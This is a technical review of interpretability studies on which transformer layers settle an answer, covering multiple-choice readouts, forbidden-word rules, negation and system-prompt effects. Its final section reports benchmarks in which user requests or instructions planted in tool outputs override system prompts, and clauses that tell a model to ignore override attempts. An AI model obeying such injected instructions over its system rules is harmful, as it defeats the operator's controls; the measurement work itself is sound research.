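An answer is causally fixed at a layer if no change at that layer or any later layer would alter it. Researchers can only show that particular changes fail to alter the answer, and the result depends on which token they change and how strongly.

A stable answer need not be fixed, because it may keep its lead only as long as nothing in the upper layers opposes it.

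### Layer 25 in Qwen

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that a model chooses among multiple-choice options at one particular layer. They applied the logit lens at every layer and ranked the four option letters by score. For each question, they noted which letter the model eventually chose, and they averaged that letter's rank over all questions. The hard decision layer is the one where this average improves most in a single step:

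$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\big[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_{\ell}\big]$$

Here $\bar r_\ell$ is the average rank of the eventual choice at layer $\ell$, and 1 is the best rank. (The printed formula has the two terms reversed, which contradicts the description beside it.) The definition gives a layer for any model, and it doesn't require the ranking to stay the same after that layer.

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets, which range from common sense to graduate-level science. In Qwen3-4B, the ranking settled at layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On QASC, whose questions require combining several facts, the average rank of the eventual choice went from 2.31 at layer 24 to 1.04 at layer 25. Since the best possible rank is 1, an average of 1.04 means the eventual choice was already first on at least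 96% of the questions.

The table compares the average accuracy of readouts from the hard decision layer upward with the accuracy of the final answer. Below that layer, accuracy was mostly close to the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Hard decision layer | CommonsenseQA: from that layer up | Final | MMLU-Pro: from that layer up | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 87% | 86% | 58% | 61% |
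| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 63% | 80% | 45% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 68% | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 56% | 72% | 45% | 47% |

These figures are relevant to early exit, which saves time by stopping at a middle layer and decoding the answer there. Qwen would lose almost nothing from early exit. Llama would lose 14 to 17 points on three of the four datasets, although on the hardest one its earlier readouts did better than its final answer. These losses don't support Aravindan and Kejriwal's suggestion that Llama could do without up to 44% of its layers and remain competitive.

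In Llama, the ranking isn't stable even from the hard decision layer onward. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual choice had an average rank of 1.97 at that layer. Since the worst possible rank is 4, another option must have ranked first on at least 32% of the questions.

The upper layers also seem to help the model answer correctly. When Aravindan and Kejriwal trained Llama further on similar questions, its final accuracy on the three datasets where the layer stayed at 18 rose by 3 to 6 points, while its average accuracy from layer 18 upward changed by between −5 and +2 points. With 100 questions per dataset, this is only a hint that the model uses its upper layers to apply what it learned.

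The labels matter too. With Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy on QASC averaged 57% from layer 25 upward but reached 77% at the last layer. With letters, the figures were 70% and 72%. The questions were the same, so the model probably didn't need the extra layers to find the right option. It may pick an option by its content first and attach the label later. Research cited in *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) found this order in multiple-choice questions. The jump at layer 25 would then show when the label becomes readable, and the model could have chosen the option earlier.

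The study therefore shows that Qwen's choice is readable and mostly stable from layer 25, but it includes no interventions, so it can't show that the choice is fixed. Gupta and colleagues found less stability with the tuned lens in Pythia-6.9B, where the leading option kept switching in later layers. They also replaced the last token's vector in a multiple-choice question with one from a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative. When they did this in the lower layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they did it in higher layers, after the valid letters had reached the top ranks, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The upper layers no longer restored the letters, but replacing the vector could still change the answer.

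### Readable halfway up, still changeable near the top

Rana tested when a model's answers become readable and whether an intervention can still change those same answers. Four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters were given 2,256 factual questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?". The answers came from a list of 62 countries, cities, languages and sports. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the last token's vectors over all the questions to which the model had given that answer, and called the average a centroid. An answer counted as readable at a layer if the vector for a new question lay closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

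In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of readable answers rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other three models showed a similar jump within one layer, at a point 62% to 71% of the way through their layers.

Rana then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved the last token's vector from the centroid of the wrong answer toward that of the right one:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

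Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% of the network's depth, it corrected 83% to 97%, while random moves of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. So an answer can be readable from the middle of the network and still be changeable near the top.

But the late moves were very large, at 42% to 49% of the vector's length, and Rana notes that moves made so close to the output could write in the answer directly. Shortly after the jump, smaller moves of 6% to 8% of the vector's length corrected only 4% to 16% of the answers. A rule can work only through the moves that the model's own layers produce. If those are small, the rule may have little effect even while the answer can still change.

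The early moves may have failed because the answer reaches the last token only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. Rana did not test this explanation. If it is right, a change can come too early at the last token and too late at the tokens that name the subject.

### Early commitment in two small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, makes the strongest claim about causal fixity. The paper uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry it to the output, and no later layer reverses it, even if the answer is wrong. The evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers).

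Jacopin started from a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhyme words at a line break, before it writes the next line. Jacopin used cross-layer transcoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a researcher can turn up or down. In one prompt for Gemma, the third line of a poem ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "out" and injected the feature for "around" at each token in turn. Injecting it at the last token raised the probability of "around" to 46%. Injecting it at any other token left the probability at about one in 20 million.

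In a revised version from July 2026, Jacopin adds that the same intervention has no effect in these models when it is applied at the line break. It works only at the position right before the next word, so the experiment gives no evidence that the models choose a rhyme a whole line ahead.

Jacopin also had Gemma complete ten couplets while skipping some of its layers.

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
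|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |

Jacopin infers from the zero rhymes in ten attempts that layers 22 to 25 are necessary for commitment. But a model that rhymes one time in five will fail ten times in a row with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. The rise from two rhymes to eight is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that commitment can be reversed. Gemma usually fails to rhyme when its last two layers run, so those layers may be overriding a rhyme that earlier layers had prepared.

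Part of the contrast between the two models is also a late reversal in Llama. With the logit lens, rhyme words appeared in Gemma at layer 14 and remained until the output. In Llama, they appeared in layers 11 to 14 and were gone by the last layer. Jacopin suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. But the two models also differ in training data and design, and the revised version of the paper calls the threshold a hypothesis.

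For factual recall, Jacopin used 89 pairs of prompts with different subjects and replaced the vectors at the subject's tokens in Llama, four layers at a time. Replacements in the lowest four layers changed 22.5% of the predictions, while those in the highest four changed none of 596. This shows only that the last token had already received the information it takes from the subject's tokens, the same handoff seen in two-step questions, though Jacopin concludes that the answer is irrevocable by layer 12. Rana corrected 83% of wrong answers in the instruction-tuned version of the same model by moving the last token's vector at about layer 14, so the answer could still change after the subject's tokens had stopped affecting it.

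Jacopin tested irrevocability directly on a single prompt. The intervention established "around" from layer 22 of 26, already late in the network, and then pushed toward "back" in layers 23 to 25 with up to twice the strength. The probability of "back" reached only 0.0014%, and that of "around" rose from 46% to 51%. The commitment may have been irrevocable, or the push toward "back" may have been weak. In the main rhyme experiment on Gemma, 98 of 136 injections left the new word with a probability below one in a million, even though Jacopin had tried to suppress its natural rival. Demonstrating irrevocability would require a control showing that the same push produces "back" when "around" isn't already established.

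Jacopin also reports that the attention head thought to carry the decision didn't respond to the correction. That head is in layer 21, below the layers that received the correction, so it could not have responded in the same pass whether or not the model had committed.

### Right answers that disappear near the top

A right answer that leads in the middle layers can still lose before the output, so commitment is not irrevocable. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports such a case. Liu gave models eight labelled examples and then a new description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", to label as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, they got 51% to 86% right.

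In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for almost every dog description in layers 9 to 11, whichever examples came first. By layer 14, the share had fallen to 0% after the all-cat examples. Liu concludes that the model works out the right label and that its upper layers then override it.

However, the share also fell after balanced examples, to 49%. This is no better than chance, so the upper layers lose the right label even without misleading examples. The figures also cover only descriptions of dogs, so middle layers that ranked "dog" higher for any animal would also score 100%. Liu checked the reverse case, cats after eight "dog" labels, for the final answers of Pythia models. Testing Llama's middle layers on descriptions of cats would show whether they distinguish the two animals.

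Activation patching gives better evidence that the examples cause the error. Liu replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from a matching prompt whose labels were balanced. In Llama, doing this in five layers closed 89% of the gap in the probability of "dog". Three of those layers (7, 9 and 10) come before any reversal appears in the readout. The misleading labels may therefore start to take effect while the right answer still appears to be ahead.

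A single correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came right before the new description, but had no effect when it came first. The model has the same number of layers to process the example in either position, so late arrival probably doesn't explain the difference.

Character counting may be a second case of late override. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the right count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong.

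To find where the count gets lost, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the model's answer and the right one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always answers "1", the last layer's attention widened the gap by 9 points on average and its MLP by 8. The MLP in the layer below added 4. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP produced nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points. Larger models, up to 9 billion parameters, and versions trained as assistants showed the same pattern.

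A growing gap is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems. Datta and colleagues measured it only in cases where the model answered wrongly, so the wrong answer had to finish ahead. If both probabilities start near zero, the gap must widen at some layer, even if the right count was never ahead. Some of the information had also disappeared before the last layers. In Qwen, a probe at the prompt's last token was less than 80% accurate in every layer. The study establishes that the count is readable at the word and that the top layers add to the wrong answer's lead, but not that the right count was ahead in earlier layers and was then overtaken.

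*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often reversals happen in ordinary text. In a 12-layer model, the tuned lens ranked the right next word first in at least one layer for 47% of about 205,000 tokens, but in the last layer for only 39%. So for about 8% of tokens, the right word ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the last. Some of these were probably early guesses at common words that happened to be right.

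### Probabilities that rise only near the output

In many models, no answer looks settled until almost the last layer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the right answer in nine models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, working through reasoning problems. The probability was near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and often increased sharply near the last layer.

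The pattern varies by model and by word. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports a sharp change between the last two readouts in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but a gradual rise in Pythia-160M. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" ranked first from the first layer after "Abraham", while "second", in a text about the speed of light, ranked first only at the last layer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of forbidden words also stays near zero until the last few layers.

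A late rise in these readouts is only weak evidence that the model decides late. Rana removed from every vector the directions that the output step uses to score the names of all 62 possible answers. Afterward, the centroids still identified 94% of the answers at 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's depth, the same share as before. Much of what distinguishes the answers therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the logit lens's scores for their names.

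Li and colleagues also subtracted the answer word's direction from the model's vectors at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter model on a planning task, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases, with the largest effect in the late layers. That is good evidence that the answer wasn't yet fixed in those layers, but it comes from only 20 problems and the most effective of four subtraction strengths. The highest strength subtracts ten times the answer's component, which leaves a component nine times as large in the opposite direction.

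While a model is writing, its preference for an answer can also settle without reliably determining the answer it gives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tracked Qwen3-4B's preference between "yes" and "no" as it worked through simple arithmetic questions. On average, the preference stopped changing 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. Steering the model's internal state shifted the preference but didn't reliably change the verdict.

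To find the real deadline for a rule, a researcher could measure how far, and in what direction, the model's own layers move the last token's vector when the rule is in the prompt. The researcher could then apply the same shift at successive layers in prompts without the rule. The deadline would be the layer at which the shift stops changing the answer, and it would probably come earlier for answers with a larger lead.

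## Forbidden words and negated questions

Rules that forbid a single word make it easy to study when an instruction takes effect, because the prompt names the word and the model only has to avoid it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested such rules on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 28 layers. Each of its 2,500 prompts has one obvious single-word answer. The prompts include facts ("The capital of France is"), idioms ("Spill the"), and surreal sentences written for the test. The model answered each prompt 16 times with an added instruction not to use the obvious word, which gave 40,000 samples.

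### Semantic pressure

Some words are harder to avoid than others. The study measures this with semantic pressure, the probability that the model gives the obvious answer when nothing forbids it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v)\,P(\text{the word ends here}\mid v)$$

The sum runs over different spellings $v$ of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and the second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". A logistic curve fitted to all the samples gives the probability that the model breaks the rule:

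$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = -2.95 + 2.76\,P_0$$

The model breaks the rule about 6% of the time when $P_0$ is 0.1 ($x = -2.67$) and 39% of the time when $P_0$ is 0.9 ($x = -0.47$). The table compares the curve with the observed rates.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
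| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

Even at a pressure of 1, the curve predicts a violation rate of only 45%, so the rule works more often than not. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

A response counted as a failure if the forbidden word was the model's top-ranked answer. At a pressure of 0.8 or more, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied, but by only 0.19 when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since the word can rank first only if its probability stays high.

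In 40% of the 624 failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. In another 33%, it had little effect on the probability. In the remaining 27%, it made the word more likely, which also happened in 13% of successes. Naming a word can evidently prime the model to use it. Such increases were typical of failures at low pressure, where the model would rarely have used the word otherwise.

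### The last six layers

With the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero until layer 21 and rises only in the last six layers, 22 to 27 (counting from 0). On high-pressure prompts without the instruction, it ends at 0.94 where the model later fails and 0.93 where it later succeeds. With the instruction, it climbs to 0.86 in failures, while in successes it peaks around layer 25 and then falls to 0.22. These drops are smaller than the ones above because the lens tracks only the word's first token, which other words can share.

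The study also divided the word's final score into the contributions of individual layers. In both successes and failures, the MLPs in layers 22 to 27 raise the forbidden word's score, while attention in the last few layers lowers it. For high-pressure prompts, the last layer's MLP adds 12.4 logits in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention subtracts 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The difference between failures and successes is therefore about seven times as large for the MLP as for attention. But a word's score matters only relative to the scores of other words, and the MLP may raise those too.

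Activation patching provides causal evidence. For 250 prompts, the study copied the last token's vector from a run without the instruction into a run with the instruction, one layer at a time. Where the model had followed the instruction, this raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 at any layer up to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27.

The effect at layer 27 is unsurprising. Only the readout remains after that layer, so the patch reproduces the answer given without the instruction. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative. Only the last two layers can still apply the instruction after that patch, yet they remove at least four-fifths of the 0.38, even though the vector they receive comes from a run without the instruction. The deadline for a rule this literal must therefore be very close to the output.

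In failures, the same patch lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had raised it on average in these prompts. This increase is not typical of failures overall, because the 250 prompts came equally from all five pressure ranges, while about 70% of all failures occur at high pressure, where the instruction usually lowers the probability a little.

### Why attention to the word doesn't predict failure

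The last token attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't identify failures. The first version of the study did not include the check on successes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Forbidden Facts* (2023) that an attention head has to find a word before suppressing it. They asked Llama-2 chat models to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while the system prompt forbade one word. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

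In the 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues split the last token's final vector into 1,057 contributions, nearly all from individual attention heads. Replacing 35 of them with the corresponding contributions from a prompt that forbade the right answer was enough to reproduce the full suppression. The ten most important heads gave about 20% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads.

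These heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was also the right answer, so some of them seem to depend on both the rule and a sign of the upcoming answer. The most important head, in layer 18, attended fully to the word only if earlier layers had processed both the word and the last token.

This kind of dependency could cause a late-arrival failure. If the answer formed in a later layer than the heads that suppress it, those heads would have nothing to match against the rule. But the suppressing heads in Llama-2 extend up to the last layer, so some of them run after the answer has formed.

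Some heads apparently suppress the expected answer when it appears in the system prompt, even if the rule doesn't forbid it. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed the sentence about the bridge with "California" 96% of the time. Adding "from California" to the system prompt's description of the assistant cut this to 18%, although nothing forbade "California".

### Traces of the forbidden word in lower layers

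Information about the forbidden word reaches the last token long before layer 22. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained linear probes to detect 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt told the model to avoid a concept, the probes detected it at the last token most clearly in layers 1 to 4. Averaged over all tokens, the signal remained strong in nearly every layer.

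Such a probe detects the concept but not whether the prompt forbids it, so the word might be present in layer 3 while the complete rule forms much later. Ramnauth and Scassellati also excluded outputs that named the concept, so their results don't show how failures differ from successes.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) place the important layers lower than *Semantic Gravity Wells* does. They told nine models not to mention a certain word, followed the instruction with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then disabled attention heads one at a time. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word. Layers 8 to 16 contained both strong suppressors and strong amplifiers, and heads from layer 20 upward had smaller effects.

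Much of this disagreement may come from the methods. Disabling a head in layer 5 also changes everything that later layers build on its output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* measures only what each layer writes directly into the final score, which favours late layers. If an early head prepares the rule and a late MLP applies it, each method would find a different part of the same process.

Mann and colleagues' evidence that prohibitions backfire also lacks a control. They compared the forbidden word's probability with its probability after the longest filler text and in prompts without the instruction. Neither comparison uses a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, so the mention alone may cause the increase.

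### What would show late arrival

In Qwen, the forbidden word becomes readable in the same layers where the instruction lowers its probability. The instruction therefore has a chance to affect the answer, and in many failures it does, but too weakly. This also fits the rise in violations with semantic pressure, because an effect of fixed size is less likely to overcome a larger lead. An explanation based on late arrival would have to account for why the instruction arrives too late mainly for words the model strongly favours, even though the prompt states the rule the same way each time.

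The best test cases for late arrival are the one-third of failures in which the instruction changed little. If the rule formed too late in these cases, back-patching its tokens, for example from layer 20 to layer 10, should restore compliance far more often than a control patch. Strengthening the last token's attention to the rule in layers 22 to 27 shouldn't help. *Semantic Gravity Wells* patched only the last token, so it doesn't rule out late arrival.

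### Building "not a gas"

A question that contains "not" requires more of the model than a forbidden word does, because the model must also find a different answer. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model could favour animals in general and make amphibians less likely (suppression). Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a representation that directly favours other animals, such as mammals (construction).

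In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for both mechanisms. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each and gave the 648 prompts to six base models of about 7 billion parameters. A model passed a prompt if it scored a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The models passed 45% to 58% of the prompts that contained "not" and 92% to 97% of those that didn't.

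Yet the models do respond to the negation. In 95% to 98% of cases, adding "not" moved the gap between the two scores in the right direction, but often not far enough to change which answer ranked first.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly at the negated word by layer 4. Zhou and colleagues restricted the last token's attention to itself and the first token of the prompt, a few neighbouring layers at a time. This restriction sharply lowered accuracy when applied around layer 14, which suggests that the last token receives the negation there. It raised accuracy when applied around layer 17 and changed little when applied near the top.

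The logit lens shows what attention delivers to the last token in the middle layers. When the prompt contained "not gas", the favoured words included "solid", and when it contained "not in Asia", they included "America". Zhou and colleagues had another language model check the ten most favoured words in each of layers 10 to 18. It found words related to "not Y" among them in more than 80% of examples, and words related to "Y" among the least favoured words in more than 30%. Both patterns were most common at layer 14.

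Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction is the main mechanism and suppression is a weaker one. The percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", and a search through 90 words will produce some matches by chance.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in the middle and upper layers that favour words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not". When they restricted the last token's attention in every layer from a certain point upward, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. In Llama, it rose from 51% to 68% when the restriction began at layer 17. This is late override, as in the labelling tasks where a correct label lost its lead in the upper layers. Late override can't explain every error, because about a third of the answers remained wrong even with the best starting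 layer for each model, chosen after trying them all.

### Keeping the category and changing the answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, reach a different diagnosis. They built 105,048 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Each of the eight models tested repeated between 37% and 71% of its correct answers to the first question when asked the second. The figure was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these may not be real failures, since the negated questions are so odd that a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

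Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, much as Qwen broke the rule more often under high semantic pressure. They also tended to fall back on a default answer for each type of question. Gemma-3-12B changed its answer 53% of the time when its original answer differed from this default, and 34% of the time when it matched.

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through Gemma's 48 layers by swapping what attention carried between tokens in versions of a question with and without the word. The negation first affects the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11. It reaches the last token mainly in layers 22 to 25, where it shifts that token's vector in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average shift at a single layer restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases where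 the model had successfully changed it.

Three changes follow in the layers above:

- Some attention heads read less from "Spain", which weakens support for "Madrid".
- Other heads read more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some MLP neurons promote a favourite city, such as Paris.

The model therefore revises its support for the original answer without replacing the whole computation. The vectors at the last token keep most of the information about the answer's type, but the preference among possible answers changes.

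When the model fails, the same changes occur but are smaller. One head in layer 31 normally gives 36% of its attention to words such as "Spain". With "not" in the question, that share dropped to 9% when the model changed its answer. When the model repeated its answer, the share dropped only from 38% to 17%.

To see whether stronger changes would help, Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that "not" had caused in 256 neurons, using 606 questions on which Gemma always repeated its answer. Repetition fell to 59%. Removing what five attention heads read from words such as "Spain" lowered it only to 95%. Doing both lowered it to 58%, while doing the same to random components left it at about 98%. Any different answer counted as a change, so the result doesn't measure how many new answers were suitable.

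This is good evidence for weak suppression. The negation reaches the last token before the layer-31 head reads from "Spain", so it arrives in time. Strengthening its effects also changes many of the failed answers. It is less clear why the suppression is too weak. Yoon and colleagues expected the paths from words such as "Spain" to support the original answer more strongly when a model failed, but they didn't find this in any of the four models they tested.

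They also trained Gemma to make larger corrections when its original answer was more confident. On held-out questions from the training source, the share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97%. On five other sources, it rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss on general tests. The model improved without any new connection from late layers to early ones. This result is consistent with weak suppression but doesn't establish it, because training might also have moved some of the computation to lower layers.

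### Where the studies disagree

A study of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, also points to the middle layers. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, used 12,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in a negation such as "not" or "cannot". They took attention outputs from the affirmative sentence and inserted them into the negated one, and this had the largest effect in layers 4 to 6. Their measure compares the probability of the same next word $t$ after each version:

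$$s = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure, although it means that the negation made the word less likely, which is usually correct. For example, "France" should become less likely after "Paris is not the capital of". By their definition, GPT-2 fails on every sentence about capitals, even though the average score of 2.04 means that negation typically made the word almost eight times less likely.

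Disabling the most influential heads raised the score on the study's own sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on 360 pairs from another dataset. The study therefore shows that GPT-2's middle layers carry information about negation, but not that these heads make the model handle negation correctly.

The three studies of negated sentences largely agree on where the effect appears, placing it between a third and just over half of the way through the layers of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, subtracting the average shift worked best at layer 13, close to layer 14, which Zhou and colleagues identified in the base model.

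Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to a separate mechanism that overrides a correct reading of "not", while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. Both could be right, because a correction is too weak only relative to what opposes it. The questions also differ. Any city except Madrid correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model can succeed by giving a default answer. A question about a material that is "not a gas" requires an answer with the right property. Restricting attention from layer 17 upward while Llama answers Yoon and colleagues' questions would show whether the same late heads cause the repetition.

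The results on forbidden words differ more sharply. In Gemma, removing the effect of "not" from the last token at the middle layers often brought back the original answer, so later layers didn't fully restore the negation. In Qwen, the last two layers could reapply a prohibition after a patch removed its effect from the last token. Differences between the models may be part of the reason, since removing the average shift also had less effect in Qwen3.5-9B than in Gemma.

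But a simpler explanation is that the tasks differ. A rule against using a word can still take effect in the upper layers, whereas the "not" in a question has to change which fact the model retrieves, and by those layers the model has mostly finished retrieving it.

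## System prompts and conflicts between system and user

Users sometimes ask for what a system prompt forbids. Developers want models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions take priority over user instructions, and both take priority over text from documents and tools. If a model works out which instruction takes priority only in its upper layers, the user's request may have shaped the answer by then.

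### How often the system prompt wins

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples, some with conflicting instructions. GPT-4o averaged 91.9% when everything was in a single message and nothing conflicted, but 70.0% when a lower-priority instruction contradicted a higher-priority one. The best open-weight model scored 48% when instructions conflicted.

Newer models do better, though on a different test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases where the user's request conflicted with it, and followed the user's instructions in 69.6% of cases where a tool's output contained a conflicting instruction. The average of the two scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across configurations.

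Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 90% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53% of the time. On 99 shared scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% when the system prompt simply stated the rule to 93.2% when it added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The extra clauses don't give the model more layers, so they seem more likely to have remedied weak suppression than late arrival. But they might also have made the rule's priority easier to recognise in lower layers, and compliance rates alone can't rule that out.

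### Measuring how much a system prompt changes

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured the effect of system prompts inside 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They combined 20 system prompts with 100 general queries, also ran each query without a system prompt, and compared the vectors from the two runs at each layer.

Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), indicates whether two sets of vectors have the same internal arrangement. Let each row of $X$ be one token's vector without the system prompt, and let the same row of $Y$ be that token's vector with it. After subtracting each column's mean,

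$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the arrangements are identical, apart from rotation and uniform rescaling. A value of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Usama and Chang call the share of layers where the average similarity falls below 0.95 the prompt's penetration:

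$$\mathrm{Pen}(s)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{CKA}_l(s)<0.95\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a prompt that pushes 8 of 32 layers below the threshold has a penetration of 25%. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is therefore about 16 standard deviations below what chance would produce. (The paper gives 300, which appears to be a mistake.)

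The table shows the averages for the 14 smaller models.

| Type of prompt | Example | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who answers in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
| Format | Only bullet points, never paragraphs | 44.5% |
| Domain | A cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

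Safety rules changed only slightly more layers than minimal prompts did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Length doesn't explain the gap between personas and safety rules, since the safety prompts were slightly longer. The largest models showed the same contrast. In Llama-3.1-70B, personas reached 81.5% of the layers and safety rules reached 9.1%.

Yet a linear probe could identify the type of prompt at every layer of the 14 smaller models. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% and never fell below 85%, compared with 21% for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that models register a safety rule without deeply acting on it, and that such rules filter at a late stage rather than constrain the main computation.

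### Are safety rules late-stage filters?

The experiment's queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, so the safety rules seldom applied. A rule against helping with violence should not change an explanation of photosynthesis, whereas an instruction to play a Shakespearean actor should turn it into verse. Even a safety rule that worked perfectly would therefore have low penetration on these queries.

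One of the four prompts in the safety group is permissive: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Its similarity scores rose and fell across the layers almost exactly as those of the safety rules did, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang infer that restrictive and permissive prompts use the same computational pathways. But the correlation shows only that similarity drops in the same layers. The vectors could be moving in opposite directions there, and both prompts call for the same ordinary answer to a harmless query.

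CKA is also blind to one simple way in which a rule could work. Suppose that a rule adds the same vector $v$ to every token's vector $x_i$ at some layer. Subtracting the mean then removes it:

$$(x_i+v)-(\bar x+v)=x_i-\bar x$$

Such a rule would leave the similarity at that layer at exactly 1, however large $v$ is, yet a probe would easily detect the shift. A shift like this can greatly affect the answer, as the one caused by "not" did in Gemma. Nobody has shown that safety rules work this way, but we can't conclude from a similarity near 1 that a model ignores them.

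Usama and Chang used activation patching to check that the layers they had identified affect behaviour. They took vectors from a run without the prompt and substituted them into the five layers the prompt had changed most, and separately into the five it had changed least. They then measured how much of the output looked like code on ten programming queries. The most-changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. However, a score for code formatting doesn't measure whether a safety rule is working. The comparison also favours the most-changed layers, because replacing a vector with a nearly identical one is bound to have little effect.

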